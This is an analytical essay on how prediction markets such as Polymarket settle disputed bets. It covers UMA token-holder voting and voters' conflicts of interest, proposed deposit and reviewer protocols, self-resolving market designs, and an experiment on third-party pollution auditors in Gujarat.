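Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, object that the fall in a token's price bears no fixed relation to what someone could gain from a particular false verdict, and that it doesn't compensate the traders who lost. Their protocol ties the deposits to the possible gain instead. If π is the most that anyone could gain by corrupting a market, and α is the share of votes needed to control the result, the total deposits behind the vote must be at least

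r = π / α

If the possible gain, π, is $6.5 million and the threshold is 65 per cent, r is $10 million. An attacker would have to control 65 per cent of that, or $6.5 million, and would lose all of it, so the attack couldn't make a profit. The protocol estimates π from a market's open interest, which is the total value of its unsettled bets.

This calculation fails when the same deposit backs several markets. Suppose one pool of $10 million backs two markets, and voters could gain $6.5 million by corrupting the verdict in either one. Each market seems safe on its own. But voters who hold $6.5 million of the pool could corrupt both verdicts and gain $13 million while losing only $6.5 million, because they can lose their deposit only once.

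Liu and colleagues therefore divide each market's requirement among its voters according to their share of the votes. If voter i commits wᵢⱼ to market j, which has total commitments of Wⱼ and a requirement of rⱼ, the voter's load is the sum over all the markets:

Σⱼ rⱼ · wᵢⱼ / Wⱼ

No voter's load may exceed their deposit. In the example, each load would be twice the deposit, so one market would have to wait. Reusing deposits lets voters spread their commitments more flexibly, but Liu and colleagues prove that a group of markets still needs total deposits at least equal to the sum of its requirements, which is $20 million here.

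### A reviewer behind the voters

Large deposits deter lying only if liars lose them. Under UMA's rule, a corrupt majority wins the vote, so it keeps its deposits and collects the honest voters' penalties. Liu and colleagues add a second tier to punish such a majority. After the vote, the market pays out at once, but the winning voters' deposits stay locked for a period (48 hours in the simulation). Anyone who thinks the verdict was wrong can post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer agrees, the payout still stands, but the voters who backed the verdict lose their deposits, which go to the traders they harmed.

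The reviewer would be an independent check if neither the fee nor any bets depended on the ruling. The vote would then no longer define the truth, but the guarantee would depend on the reviewer. The proof assumes that someone appeals every corrupt verdict before the deadline and that the reviewer always rules correctly. It doesn't cover who appoints the reviewer or what happens if an attacker bribes them. It also assumes that every question has one correct answer. When traders disagree about what a question means, the reviewer has no clear error to punish.

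Liu and colleagues keep the vote even when a trustworthy reviewer could decide every dispute, because most disputes are routine. In 54 per cent of 3,323 past UMA votes, voters found that someone had proposed an answer too early. Voters can handle these cases, so the reviewer only has to decide appeals.

### What it costs to get voters to check

Voters also need a reason to look at the evidence, which takes time. The protocol offers a fixed sum for each disputed market and divides it among the voters in proportion to their deposits. Suppose a market needs $10 million in deposits, one voter has $6 million and another has $4 million, and each spends $1 worth of time checking the evidence. A reward of $2.50 is enough, because the smaller voter's 40 per cent share is $1.

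To estimate realistic rewards, Liu and colleagues combined the open interest of 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets from before June 2026 with the stakes that UMA voters held at the time. Nobody knows what checking costs voters, so they ran the simulation with three different average costs. The table shows the reward that would have been enough for 99 per cent of the markets with sufficient deposits.

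| Average cost of checking, per voter | Reward per market |
|---|---|
| $0.20 | about $20 |
| $1 | about $120 |
| $4 | about $480 |

Even the highest figure is below the $750 bond that the loser of a dispute forfeits. The researchers also settled markets in batches, using a more cautious rule and the highest checking cost. Of these batches, 95 per cent needed less than $440, but the most expensive 1 per cent needed more than $4,000. For another 24 markets, no reward was enough, because the possible gain in each was larger than the stake needed to control UMA's vote.

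The rewards are low partly because a few large holders can supply all the required deposits, so the protocol needs to pay only a few people to check. A verdict may therefore come from one or two voters, and its accuracy then depends heavily on their fear of the reviewer.

The estimates also leave out two costs that grow with the deposit, and large holders might reasonably ask to be paid for both. At a return of 5 per cent a year, locking up $10 million for two days costs about $2,700. Voters would also risk their whole deposit on the reviewer's judgement, compared with 0.1 per cent under UMA's rule. If the reviewer wrongly punished one honest verdict in 10,000, the expected loss on $10 million would be another $1,000.

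The model assumes that every voter has checked the evidence and found the right answer, so it excludes the lazy voting that is a problem in other schemes based on agreement. The cheapest scenario, at $0.20 a check, represents voters who use AI tools. Kota had three language models settle 1,189 questions from Kalshi and found that their errors were correlated, at between 0.53 and 0.69 for each pair of models. Voters who all relied on such tools could honestly agree on the same wrong answer, and a rule like UMA's would reward them for it.

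## Polymarket's disputed bets, 2025 and 2026

When people challenge a proposed result on Polymarket twice, UMA's token holders decide which side of the bet gets paid. A token holder can vote on a bet while owning shares in it, and can have far more money at stake in those shares than UMA pays for a winning vote or takes away for a losing one.

Suppose voters have staked 20 million tokens worth $1 each, and one voter holds 400,000 of them. If four-fifths of the tokens back the winning answer, voting with the losers rather than the winners costs the voter about $500. If the voter also owns 50,000 shares that each pay $1 if a false outcome wins, that outcome is worth $50,000 to them. Voting for it pays if their vote raises its chances by more than about one percentage point, ignoring any fall in the token's price. Two per cent of the tokens could do that in a close vote, but not in a lopsided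 one.

### How many voters hold bets

The Wall Street Journal published an analysis of blockchain records in May 2026, which is summarised in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026). The newspaper directly linked at least 60 per cent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the result. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half the voting power.

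The figure of one in five is a better measure of conflicts of interest, since having a Polymarket account isn't a conflict in itself. But it counts a dispute even if the voter's bet was tiny, and it doesn't show whether the voter chose the outcome they had bet on or affected the result. It is also probably too low, because a voter can hold tokens in one wallet and place bets from another that nobody has linked to it.

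Because votes are concentrated, a single conflicted voter is more dangerous. An answer needs 65 per cent of the staked tokens, so ten holders with half of them could block any answer by acting together, though they would need other voters to pass one.

By 18 May 2026, more than 1,150 disputed Polymarket markets had gone to arbitration that year, more than in all of 2025. Chepkova describes disputes as growing with the platform, so any given bet may be no more likely to be disputed than before.

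Very few bets are disputed. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts 4,334 disputes for about 2.12 million UMA settlements up to 1 September 2026, or 0.2 per cent. But disputed bets can involve a lot of money. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports 558 disputed events among the 140,582 on Polymarket in October 2025. Trading in disputed markets came to $972 million, or about $1.7 million per disputed event.

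### The Ukraine mineral deal

In March 2025, people had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. The market resolved to "Yes" in late March, but Ukraine and the United States didn't sign a deal until 30 April. Press reports at the time attributed about 5 million of the UMA tokens in the vote on the outcome, roughly a quarter of the total, to one holder using three accounts. Polymarket told users that the result went against its own clarification of the rules, but refused to give refunds.

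Many traders saw this as a large holder forcing through a false result for profit, but the holder could not have done it alone. If voters used 20 million tokens, "Yes" needed at least 13 million, so at least 8 million came from other people. Some of them may also have owned "Yes" shares. Others may have expected "Yes" to win and voted for it to avoid the penalty for being on the losing side.

The wording also left some room for argument, because a government can announce that it agrees to a deal before it signs one. Still, of the three disputes, this one gives the strongest reason to suspect a wrong verdict, because the voters went against the platform's published interpretation of its own question. Showing corruption would also require evidence that the people whose votes decided the outcome stood to gain from it.

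### Zelensky's suit

In another market, people bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would appear in public in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Wen and colleagues recount that some people called this a suit, while others objected that it lacked a tie or that the pieces didn't match. People proposed both "Yes" and "No", and others disputed both. In July, the token holders settled on "No". The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) puts trading in the suit market at $237 million.

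Losing traders complained that a small group controlled the vote and had judged by taste. Hart Lambur, a co-founder of UMA, denied manipulation. Photographs can't settle the dispute, because everyone agreed on what Zelensky had worn and disagreed only about whether to call it a suit. Careful voters with no money at stake could also have disagreed.

UMA relies on a fall in its token's price to deter false verdicts, but the price may hardly move if half the public thinks a verdict was reasonable. A voter with money at stake who wants to profit from a false verdict therefore risks less on an unclear question than on a clear one.

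### Strategy's bitcoin sale

The company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is known for buying and holding bitcoin. Polymarket users traded more than $60 million on whether it would sell any by 31 May 2026. On 1 June, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May. It was Strategy's first bitcoin sale since December 2022.

Strategy's bitcoin sale met the deadline, but the public learned of it a day late. Proposers twice answered "No", and others challenged both answers. On 1 June, Polymarket added a note to the market page that confirmation after the deadline did not count. The token holders finished voting on 3 June, and 98.6 per cent of voting power backed "No", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). Two versions of the same bet with later deadlines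 had already resolved to "Yes" without dispute, as The Defiant reports, so the disagreement was about whether the sale or its announcement had to meet the deadline.

A 98.6 per cent vote for "No" is weak evidence of corruption here. An honest voter who followed Polymarket's note would choose "No", and so would someone protecting a bet on "No". A voter who preferred "Yes" but expected everyone else to follow the note would also choose "No", to avoid the penalty. The trader willo2 argued before the vote ended that UMA's voters had to ratify the result even if they found it ridiculous, because Polymarket had written it into the rules.

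"No" finished almost 34 percentage points above the 65 per cent that UMA requires, so conflicted voters would have needed about a third of the voting power to change the result. That is possible because a few wallets hold so many of the votes. Eric Conner, a cryptocurrency analyst, said that large holders use ambiguous rules to rescue their own positions. The Journal's figures make the general accusation plausible, but they don't show who voted to protect a bet in this case.

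The evidence against Polymarket's handling of the rules is stronger. Polymarket published the note after the filing had revealed the sale, when people had already bet. The trader willo2 claimed to have lost $500,000 after Polymarket kept betting open on 1 June. Another trader had paid about $35,000 for almost 50,000 "Yes" shares, or about 70 cents each, which suggests that buyers had at one point thought "Yes" was likely. Polymarket says it can publish clarifications during trading, but that they can't change a question's fundamental intent. Traders on the losing side thought the note had changed that intent.

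Galaxy Research, part of a cryptocurrency company, recommended fixing the criteria when a market opens and settling verifiable events automatically. Fixed criteria would have helped in Strategy's case, but they may not prevent most disputes. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones, and asked them to predict which would end in a dispute. The best model was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes come mainly from later events and conflicting reports. The models may instead have been poor at spotting gaps in the rules before anything had exposed them.

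### The Iran market and a lawsuit

An even larger bet was in dispute within two weeks of the Strategy vote. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) describes a market that required a "permanent" end to hostilities between the United States and Iran. The two countries had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Nine token holders controlled half the voting power. A truce can be declared permanent and still fail a month later, so even well-informed voters had to decide whether the rules required lasting peace or only a promise of it.

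Vigna (2026) reported in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* that a July 2026 lawsuit alleged Polymarket's process for finding the truth was open to manipulation. The record of voters' holdings supports that claim, but proving that somebody manipulated a particular verdict is much harder, especially when the question had more than one reasonable answer.

### A voter who traded, and his defence

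UMA.rocks, a group of UMA voters, removed a prominent member known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted that he regularly voted on bets he held. He defended the practice, telling the Journal that the only alternative to traders with a conflict of interest was "morons with no conflict of interest".

His argument has some merit. Someone with money on a bet has a reason to read its rules closely and follow the news about it, while UMA itself gives voters little reason to do so. But the bet pays out for only one of the two answers, so a trader who discovers that their side is wrong has a strong reason to keep quiet.

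Traders could contribute their knowledge without voting. Polymarket allows 24 to 48 hours for debate before each vote, when people can submit evidence in UMA's online channels. Traders on each side would have good reason to find the best evidence for their answer, and people without bets could then decide. Scout's defence therefore depends on whether someone with no stake can judge well after reading the evidence.

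In a partial test, Wen and colleagues asked five language models to settle 259 disputed markets, using the official rules and a web search limited to information from before the decision. Each model answered three times, and the researchers took its most common answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final result in 232 cases, or 89.6 per cent. Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did almost as well, while two OpenAI models matched it in 78 and 71 per cent of cases.

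Scout's claim looks too strong, because models that owned no shares could find enough public information to reach the same answer as UMA in about nine cases out of ten. The newer models available by late 2026 could probably have done at least as well.

The comparison has a serious weakness, though. The researchers treated UMA's result as the correct answer, so if a model's answer differed from a corrupt verdict, they counted the model as wrong. The 27 cases in which DeepSeek differed from UMA could include mistakes by the model, mistakes by UMA and questions with no clear answer. These cases also matter most to Scout's argument, because obvious results don't need an expert trader to confirm them.

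Some of the 259 results may never have gone to a vote of token holders, because the sample included any resolved market with at least one dispute, and a vote requires two. The web search could also have returned traders' arguments or market prices that already pointed to the eventual result.

A better test would compare disputes in which voters held bets with those in which they didn't. If the bets distorted verdicts, models or a panel of outside experts should disagree with UMA more often when voters held bets. Researchers could combine the kind of wallet links the Journal used with the disputes Wen and colleagues collected, then ask people who hadn't seen UMA's answers to judge those disputes.

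### Fewer proposers and more control

Polymarket's main reform in 2025 was to limit who could propose results. On 6 August, UMA's token holders approved a plan to move Polymarket to a managed oracle contract, which lets administrators control individual requests. The Block reports that the first list of approved proposers had 37 addresses. These belonged to employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA, and to users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95 per cent accuracy. Anyone could still dispute a proposal.

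The change addressed the problem of inexperienced people proposing answers too early, which happened often and could delay a market by up to four days. But it did not change the token holders' bets or voting power. Critics called it a step towards centralisation and said that more explicit rules would do more to prevent disputes. The number of disputes kept rising, though it might have risen faster without the change.

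Polymarket has removed voters from some simple bets. For markets on whether a cryptocurrency will go up or down, it uses prices from Chainlink, a company that supplies data to blockchains. If the average price at the end is at least as high as the average at the start, "Up" wins. The prices alone determine the result, so nobody can vote for their own bet. A trader could still try to move the cryptocurrency's price, which may be one reason to use averages. In August 2026, Polymarket lengthened the averaging period for its five-minute markets from 30 to 60 seconds.

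Hyperliquid, a rival trading platform, has gone further. Since 2 May 2026, according to The Defiant, the computers that run its blockchain have settled outcome markets using automated newsfeed software and a data source chosen in advance. This suits questions such as whether a price passed a certain level. It would have been less useful for the question about Zelensky's jacket, unless the market had named a publication whose description would decide the answer.

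### Who has the last word

In the autumn of 2026, Polymarket was introducing new contracts, called Protocol V2, alongside its older ones. In July, OpenZeppelin (2026) audited the part that connects the new contracts to UMA. The design relies on several trusted parties. UMA opens each request for an answer, and only an approved *resolver* can make the answer final. If the resolver never acts, the market can remain unsettled indefinitely.

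A first challenge automatically creates a new request, and the market follows the answer to the new request. UMA's voters still rule on the original request, but their ruling decides only who gets the bonds. Only a second challenge leads to a vote that decides the market. Polymarket was still using this process on 6 December 2026, when EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reported that people had challenged two "Yes" proposals on a bet about wallets linked to bitcoin's inventor.

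The V2 contracts include what OpenZeppelin calls an override, which lets an administrator or arbitrator on Polymarket's side resolve a market directly. In its audit, OpenZeppelin describes the override as a way to rescue stuck markets, for example when a technical change makes a result impossible to dispute. The Defiant wrote in June 2026 that Polymarket can't override the vote, but OpenZeppelin doesn't say whether Polymarket could use the override against a verdict the voters had already reached.

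Polymarket's older contracts already gave approved accounts an emergency power to resolve certain markets made up of several linked questions, according to ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit*. Polymarket's developer guide, *Get resolution state*, now lists "arbitration" as a possible status for a market and describes a field that records whether arbitration took place. The guide also allows for an ordinary blockchain account, controlled by whoever has its key, to report the result instead of UMA or Chainlink.

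Token holders still decide normal disputes, but on V2 markets Polymarket's side also has the technical power to settle a bet without them. Neither the audit nor the developers' guide identifies the arbitrator or gives general rules for when one may step in. An arbitrator who answered to Polymarket would also have to consider the company's interests, so they would not be an independent check on the voters.

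Polymarket has considerable influence even without an override, because it writes the questions and can publish clarifications that voters are supposed to consider. Voters went against its clarification in the Ukraine dispute, but almost all of them followed the one in the Strategy dispute. V2 keeps a permanent history of clarifications, so traders can at least see what Polymarket added and when.

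### Kalshi's decisions in-house

Kalshi settles disputes itself, under rules it has filed with its regulator, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), so traders know who made a decision and can complain to the regulator. Nic Carter, a partner at the investment firm Castle Island Ventures, told the Journal that Polymarket should take responsibility for disputes instead of leaving them to anonymous token holders. Chepkova notes that using UMA had strengthened Polymarket's argument that it was a decentralised offshore system outside the CFTC's jurisdiction.

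Kalshi has a financial interest in these decisions. It earns money from trading, so it has reason to avoid a ruling that would drive away its biggest customers. It may also hesitate to admit that it wrote a question badly, because traders could then ask for compensation. An affiliated firm, Kalshi Trading, has also traded on the exchange and could gain or lose from a ruling if it held a position.

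Apart from such positions, Kalshi gains little directly from choosing "Yes" over "No", because the losing traders' money pays the winners. In most disputes it has its reputation and future business at stake, and these often favour an accurate answer. But a UMA voter with a bet can earn the full payout from a single false verdict and may never need the other traders' business again.

Polymarket's token votes and bets appear on public blockchains, which let the Journal match voters with their holdings and count the conflicts of interest. An exchange that decides disputes internally leaves no such public record, so traders depend on the company and its regulator to find out whether anyone who influenced a ruling had bet on the outcome. Polymarket now also has a CFTC-registered exchange in the United States, but the international market that took the Strategy bets still uses UMA.

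## Prediction markets that settle without an outside answer

UMA's voters mostly decide questions whose answers somebody could look up. Some questions won't have such an answer for decades, and others, such as whether a policy caused a fall in crime, have none at all. A market on either kind of question could pay its traders according to its own final price, which would make that price a coupled signal.

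Suppose "yes" shares on the crime question cost 60 cents, and a trader has good evidence that the policy did nothing. In an ordinary market, the trader could sell and wait for the result. Here no result will come, so selling pays only if the final price is below 60 cents. If the trader expects other people to keep buying, the profitable move is to buy too, despite the evidence. Someone who wants a high price for other reasons can push it up, and nobody can count on making money by pushing it back down. Lehmann calls such a market a bubble without a fundamental value.

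Buterin defended SchellingCoin by arguing that the truth is the natural answer to coordinate on. This argument is weaker in a market because traders can watch the price and coordinate on its movements instead.

### Scoring traders against a later report

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that its own traders settle, in which the trader whose report settles it gets no reward for guessing. Traders arrive one at a time, and each takes part once. Each trader sees all earlier reports, adds their own evidence and states a probability that the answer is "yes". After each report, the market has a small probability α of closing.

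The last report, r, then stands in for the answer. The last k traders, including the one who made that report, receive a flat fee. Each earlier trader receives

r · ln(qₜ / qₜ₋₁) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − qₜ) / (1 − qₜ₋₁))

where qₜ is the trader's own report and qₜ₋₁ is the one before it. A trader gains by leaving the price closer to the last report than they found it, and loses by leaving it further away. This is a proper scoring rule with the last report in place of the real outcome, so Lehmann classes the design as peer prediction carried out in sequence.

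The last trader has great power over everyone else's pay. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a set of notes on related designs, points out that the random closing time protects against abuse of this power, because traders can't know they are last until it is too late to use it.

### An example with three traders

Suppose the market opens at 50 per cent, and each trader privately sees a clue that is right 70 per cent of the time. The first trader's clue points to "yes", so they report 70 per cent. The second trader's clue also points to "yes", which raises the probability to 84.5 per cent. The market closes after the third trader, and only that trader gets the flat fee (k = 1).

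| Trader | Report | Payment if the third clue is "no" | Payment if the third clue is "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Second | 84.5% | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Third | 70% or 92.7% | flat fee | flat fee |

The second trader can lose money despite reporting honestly, but honesty is still the better choice. Given what they know, the third clue will be "yes" with probability 64 per cent, so the last report will average 84.5 per cent, which is exactly their own belief. An honest report earns 0.057 on average. If the second trader pretended to have seen "no" and reported 50 per cent, they would lower the third trader's report too, but would earn only 0.040 on average.

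### Misleading the traders who come later

Lying pays more when later traders know little. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market opens at 50 per cent, and the first trader's clue leads them to believe the probability is either 49 or 99 per cent. The next trader has almost no evidence of their own. A first trader who believes 49 per cent earns almost nothing by reporting it, but can claim 99 per cent and persuade the next trader to report about the same. The first trader then earns about 0.64 under the payment formula.

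The remedy is to place enough well-informed traders between the person being scored and the last report. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the gap between a trader's true belief and what they expect the last report to be, whatever false clue they claim, is at most

¼ · ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) · (1 − δ)ᵏ

Here η is the smallest probability of any clue, and δ is larger when clues better distinguish "yes" from "no". For clues that are right 70 per cent of the time, the limit is about 20 percentage points with 10 later traders, 3.5 with 30, and 0.6 with 50.

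An organiser who wanted 30 later traders and about 100 scored ones would set α to 1/130. Each trader would then have about a one in five chance of receiving only the flat fee. If the organiser has k people it trusts, it could put them last instead. Karger's earlier experiment gives some support to that version, because people in it forecast more accurately when rewarded for matching superforecasters.

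Srinivasan and colleagues also give a formula for a k that should make honesty strictly best at any price. For the 70 per cent clues, it requires six later traders. That seems too few when the price is close to 0 or 100 per cent. At a price of 99.9 per cent, a trader whose clue also points to "yes" expects to earn about 0.0002 by being honest and about 0.0006 by pretending to have seen "no", because six more clues don't cancel the lie's effect on the last report. These amounts are tiny, but in a long market with honest traders, the price would be close to 0 or 100 per cent much of the time.

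### What the proof assumes and leaves open

The main theorem shows that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader gains by lying if everyone else reports honestly and expects honesty. It assumes that traders share the same starting beliefs, reason perfectly from evidence and care only about their average payment. It also assumes that every trader has at least slightly useful evidence and that no single clue is enough to determine the answer.

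The most demanding assumption is that clues are independent once the truth is fixed. This might hold for traders who each examined a separate sample of crime records, but not for traders who all read the same newspaper article. If the article was wrong and they treated it as many separate pieces of evidence, the last report would assign a high probability to the wrong answer, and the formula would reward the people who followed the article. A trader who found the mistake would lose money unless later traders found it too, whereas in an ordinary market that trader would profit when the result came in.

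Theorists make the same assumption about ordinary markets to show that traders reveal information promptly. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) recounts that traders rush to trade on clues that are independent given the truth, but wait as long as possible if the clues are unconditionally independent. The rule that each person reports only once prevents waiting, but an organiser has to enforce it. *Carroll Mechanisms* lists that rule as a concern and says that opening the design to anyone who wants to join is likely to be difficult. Someone with two accounts could make a false report early and return later to confirm it.

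Uninformative equilibria also remain, in which all traders repeat the same number. Nobody then improves on the previous report, so every scored trader after the first earns zero, which is less than traders earn on average by reporting honestly. This is an advantage over output agreement, where blind raters earn the most. It may not be enough when traders must work to find evidence, a case Srinivasan and colleagues leave to future research.

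Another version pays traders sooner by scoring each one against the report a fixed number of places later. If that number is even, traders can alternate between reporting 0 and 100 per cent. Each trader then completely contradicts the previous report and exactly matches the later one, which earns an unlimited payment. Scoring everyone against the same final report removes this equilibrium and limits the organiser's losses.

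### Trading fees that pay voters for honesty

*Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) addresses the conflict of interest that UMA's voters face. Its design lets voters own shares in the market they settle and uses a trading fee to make an honest vote worth more than a false one.

After trading ends, m voters each answer "yes" or "no" without seeing the other votes. Each share pays a dollar times the fraction who voted "yes", so it pays 80 cents if eight out of ten did. One vote can change a share's value by only 1/m dollars, whereas a deciding vote under majority rule could change it by a whole dollar. A voter with n shares gains n/m dollars from a false vote.

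To outweigh this gain, the market pairs each voter with another and pays them only if their answers match. A match on "yes" pays s(1 − c) and a match on "no" pays sc, where s sets the size of the payments. The number c lies halfway between two probabilities: the chance that another voter says "yes" when you saw "yes", and the chance when you saw "no". The difference between those probabilities, δ, measures how clear the question is. If the other voters are honest, an honest vote earns sδ/2 more than a false one, so honesty wins when

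s ≥ 2n / (mδ)

The payments to all m voters then come to at most 2n/δ. For a perfectly clear question, the fees must raise $2 for every share held by the voter with the most shares. Adding voters doesn't reduce this sum, because each vote moves the price less but each voter also receives less.

A fee of f on the amount a trader puts at risk also stops share prices from falling below f/(1 + f). A voter who spends at most B can therefore hold no more than B(1 + f)/f shares. If traders together risk M, the fees cover the payments when

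fM ≥ 2B(1 + f) / (fδ)

Suppose traders risk $1 million, no voter risks more than $1,000, and the fee is 5 per cent. The fees raise $50,000. A voter could hold at most 21,000 shares, so a perfectly clear question needs $42,000, which the fees cover. If δ is 0.5, the market needs $84,000, which is more than the fees raise.

Freeman and colleagues consider fees of 2 to 5 per cent typical. In the example above, the formula gives a lowest workable fee of about 4.6 per cent, and they estimate roughly 4 per cent. These figures allow for a voter who keeps returning to buy at the lowest possible price. If each person trades only once, a fee below 5 per cent can be enough even when one voter supplies 2 per cent of the money.

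The limit on each voter's spending is hard to enforce, since the design also assumes that nobody can tell which trades a voter made. Freeman and colleagues suggest choosing the voters after trading closes, so that an attacker can't buy shares in a market they know they will settle. That would have helped on Polymarket. But the calculation covers only one dishonest voter among honest ones, so it doesn't rule out a group of voters with similar bets lying together. Freeman and colleagues also acknowledge that uninformative equilibria could pay voters more than honesty does.

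### Traders who gain from the price itself

A trader can also have a stake in what other people do with the forecast. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, gives the example of a health agency that buys flu vaccine according to a market's forecast. A vaccine maker that trades in that market earns more if the price ends high. The real flu season still settles the bets, so a false report costs the company money inside the market.

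In their model, Alice trades first and gains from a high final price, and Bob trades second with no such stake. Bob knows about Alice's stake but can't see her evidence. In one example, Alice's honest forecast is 64 per cent if her evidence is encouraging and 54 per cent if it isn't, and her outside gain equals the final price. If Bob believed whatever she reported, Alice could report 64 per cent despite discouraging evidence, losing 0.021 in the market but gaining 0.1 outside it.

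Bob therefore has reason to distrust a report of 64 per cent, but Alice can still convince him that her evidence is encouraging by reporting about 74.7 per cent. If her evidence were discouraging, she would lose as much in the market from a report that high as she could gain outside it, whereas with encouraging evidence she loses only 0.028. Bob works out what she saw and corrects for the exaggeration, so the final price reflects everything the two of them know.

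An equilibrium of this kind exists exactly when Y_H ≥ Y_T. Y_H is the highest report Alice would be willing to make with encouraging evidence if it convinced Bob, and Y_T is the same limit when her evidence is discouraging. In the example, they are 82.7 and 74.7 per cent. The condition always holds when Alice's and Bob's evidence is independent. It can fail if Alice has much more to gain from deceiving Bob when her evidence is discouraging. Even when it holds, there may be other equilibria in which Alice hides some or all of what she knows.

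The result changes if Bob is unsure whether Alice has an outside stake. With a large stake, Alice could report 64 per cent on discouraging evidence, the same figure she would honestly report on encouraging evidence if she had no stake. Chen and colleagues prove that some information is then lost if the stake is large enough. This is a good argument for making traders disclose their interests, though that is difficult where one person can use several unlinked wallets.

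Exaggeration would probably cost Alice less in a self-resolving market than in one settled by an outside answer. If later traders believed her, she would also move the report that determines her pay. Srinivasan and colleagues don't include outside stakes in their model, so their theorem doesn't rule out exaggeration by a trader who has one, such as a vaccine maker.

Evidence from ordinary markets is more encouraging. Chen and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Robin Hanson and others in which half the traders earned extra money if prices were high. These traders tried to raise prices, but the others responded by accepting lower ones, and the market stayed as accurate as before. In the 1999 Berlin state election, a party urged its members to buy its contracts, but this affected the price only temporarily. In the model in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), manipulation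 can have lasting effects, although later trades partly undo them, and markets with more traders are harder to manipulate.

### Experiments so far

*Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020) compared markets that paid according to real events with otherwise identical simple self-resolving markets, which paid according to features of the market itself. It found that their average accuracy was practically equivalent, and that prices in matching markets moved together much more closely than prices in randomly paired ones. This is evidence against the claim that traders will ignore the facts whenever the price settles the bets, but it doesn't show that such a market would withstand manipulation by someone with a large outside stake.

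A market on whether scientific findings would replicate predicted 75 per cent of the outcomes correctly. The organisers paid traders according to the final prices because the replications took too long. Lehmann points out that the traders had expected the real results to settle their bets, so they had the usual reason to be accurate. The market therefore does not add support for settling without an outside answer.

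Nobody appears to have published an experiment on the random-closing design, and Srinivasan and colleagues call such tests the most important next step. Freeman and colleagues checked their fees only by calculation, and no experiment on their full design seems to exist either. Rahman and colleagues contrast such theoretical schemes with UMA and Kleros, whose token-holder votes have already settled billions of dollars.

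## Auditors and evaluators paid by those they judge

A factory that has to prove it is within pollution limits usually hires an auditor to take the measurements. The auditor wants to be hired again, and the factory's owners want it to pass. The auditor's income therefore depends partly on satisfying the client, but unlike a coupled signal, the client's satisfaction doesn't define the correct reading, because a second person can measure the smoke from the same chimney.

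*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best experimental evidence on what happens when firms no longer pay their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors, then sent other people to repeat the auditors' measurements.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat before the reform

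The Gujarat High Court set up the audits in 1996 because government inspections weren't keeping pollution down. Each year, the most polluting plants had to send the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, a report from an auditor they chose and paid. The auditor visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons and measured the pollutants in its wastewater and boiler smoke.

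The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

Prices suggested that these rules weren't working. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. An auditor who did all the work at the average price would have lost about 16,000 rupees. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000.

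The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them. Industry didn't want the audits. According to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds studies of development programmes, industry representatives repeatedly asked for more time and petitioned the court to reconsider the whole system.

### The experiment

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were subject to this kind of audit, most of them textile factories. The researchers and the regulator randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

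Each plant in the new system had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's, to re-measure a random fifth of the readings. The auditors knew these checks could happen. The colleges never audited this class of plant, so they had no clients there to protect.

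In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched those of the colleges. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

### False reports and actual pollution

The readings for airborne particles show most clearly how the old system worked. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit, and that 73 per cent of all plants were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59 per cent were over the limit. Auditors were apparently inventing figures low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious.

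The table covers all the pollutants, as measured near the end of the second year.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80 per cent of the false passes. In 2010, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported fewer passes for plants that hadn't chosen it, so the drop didn't come from attracting more honest auditors.

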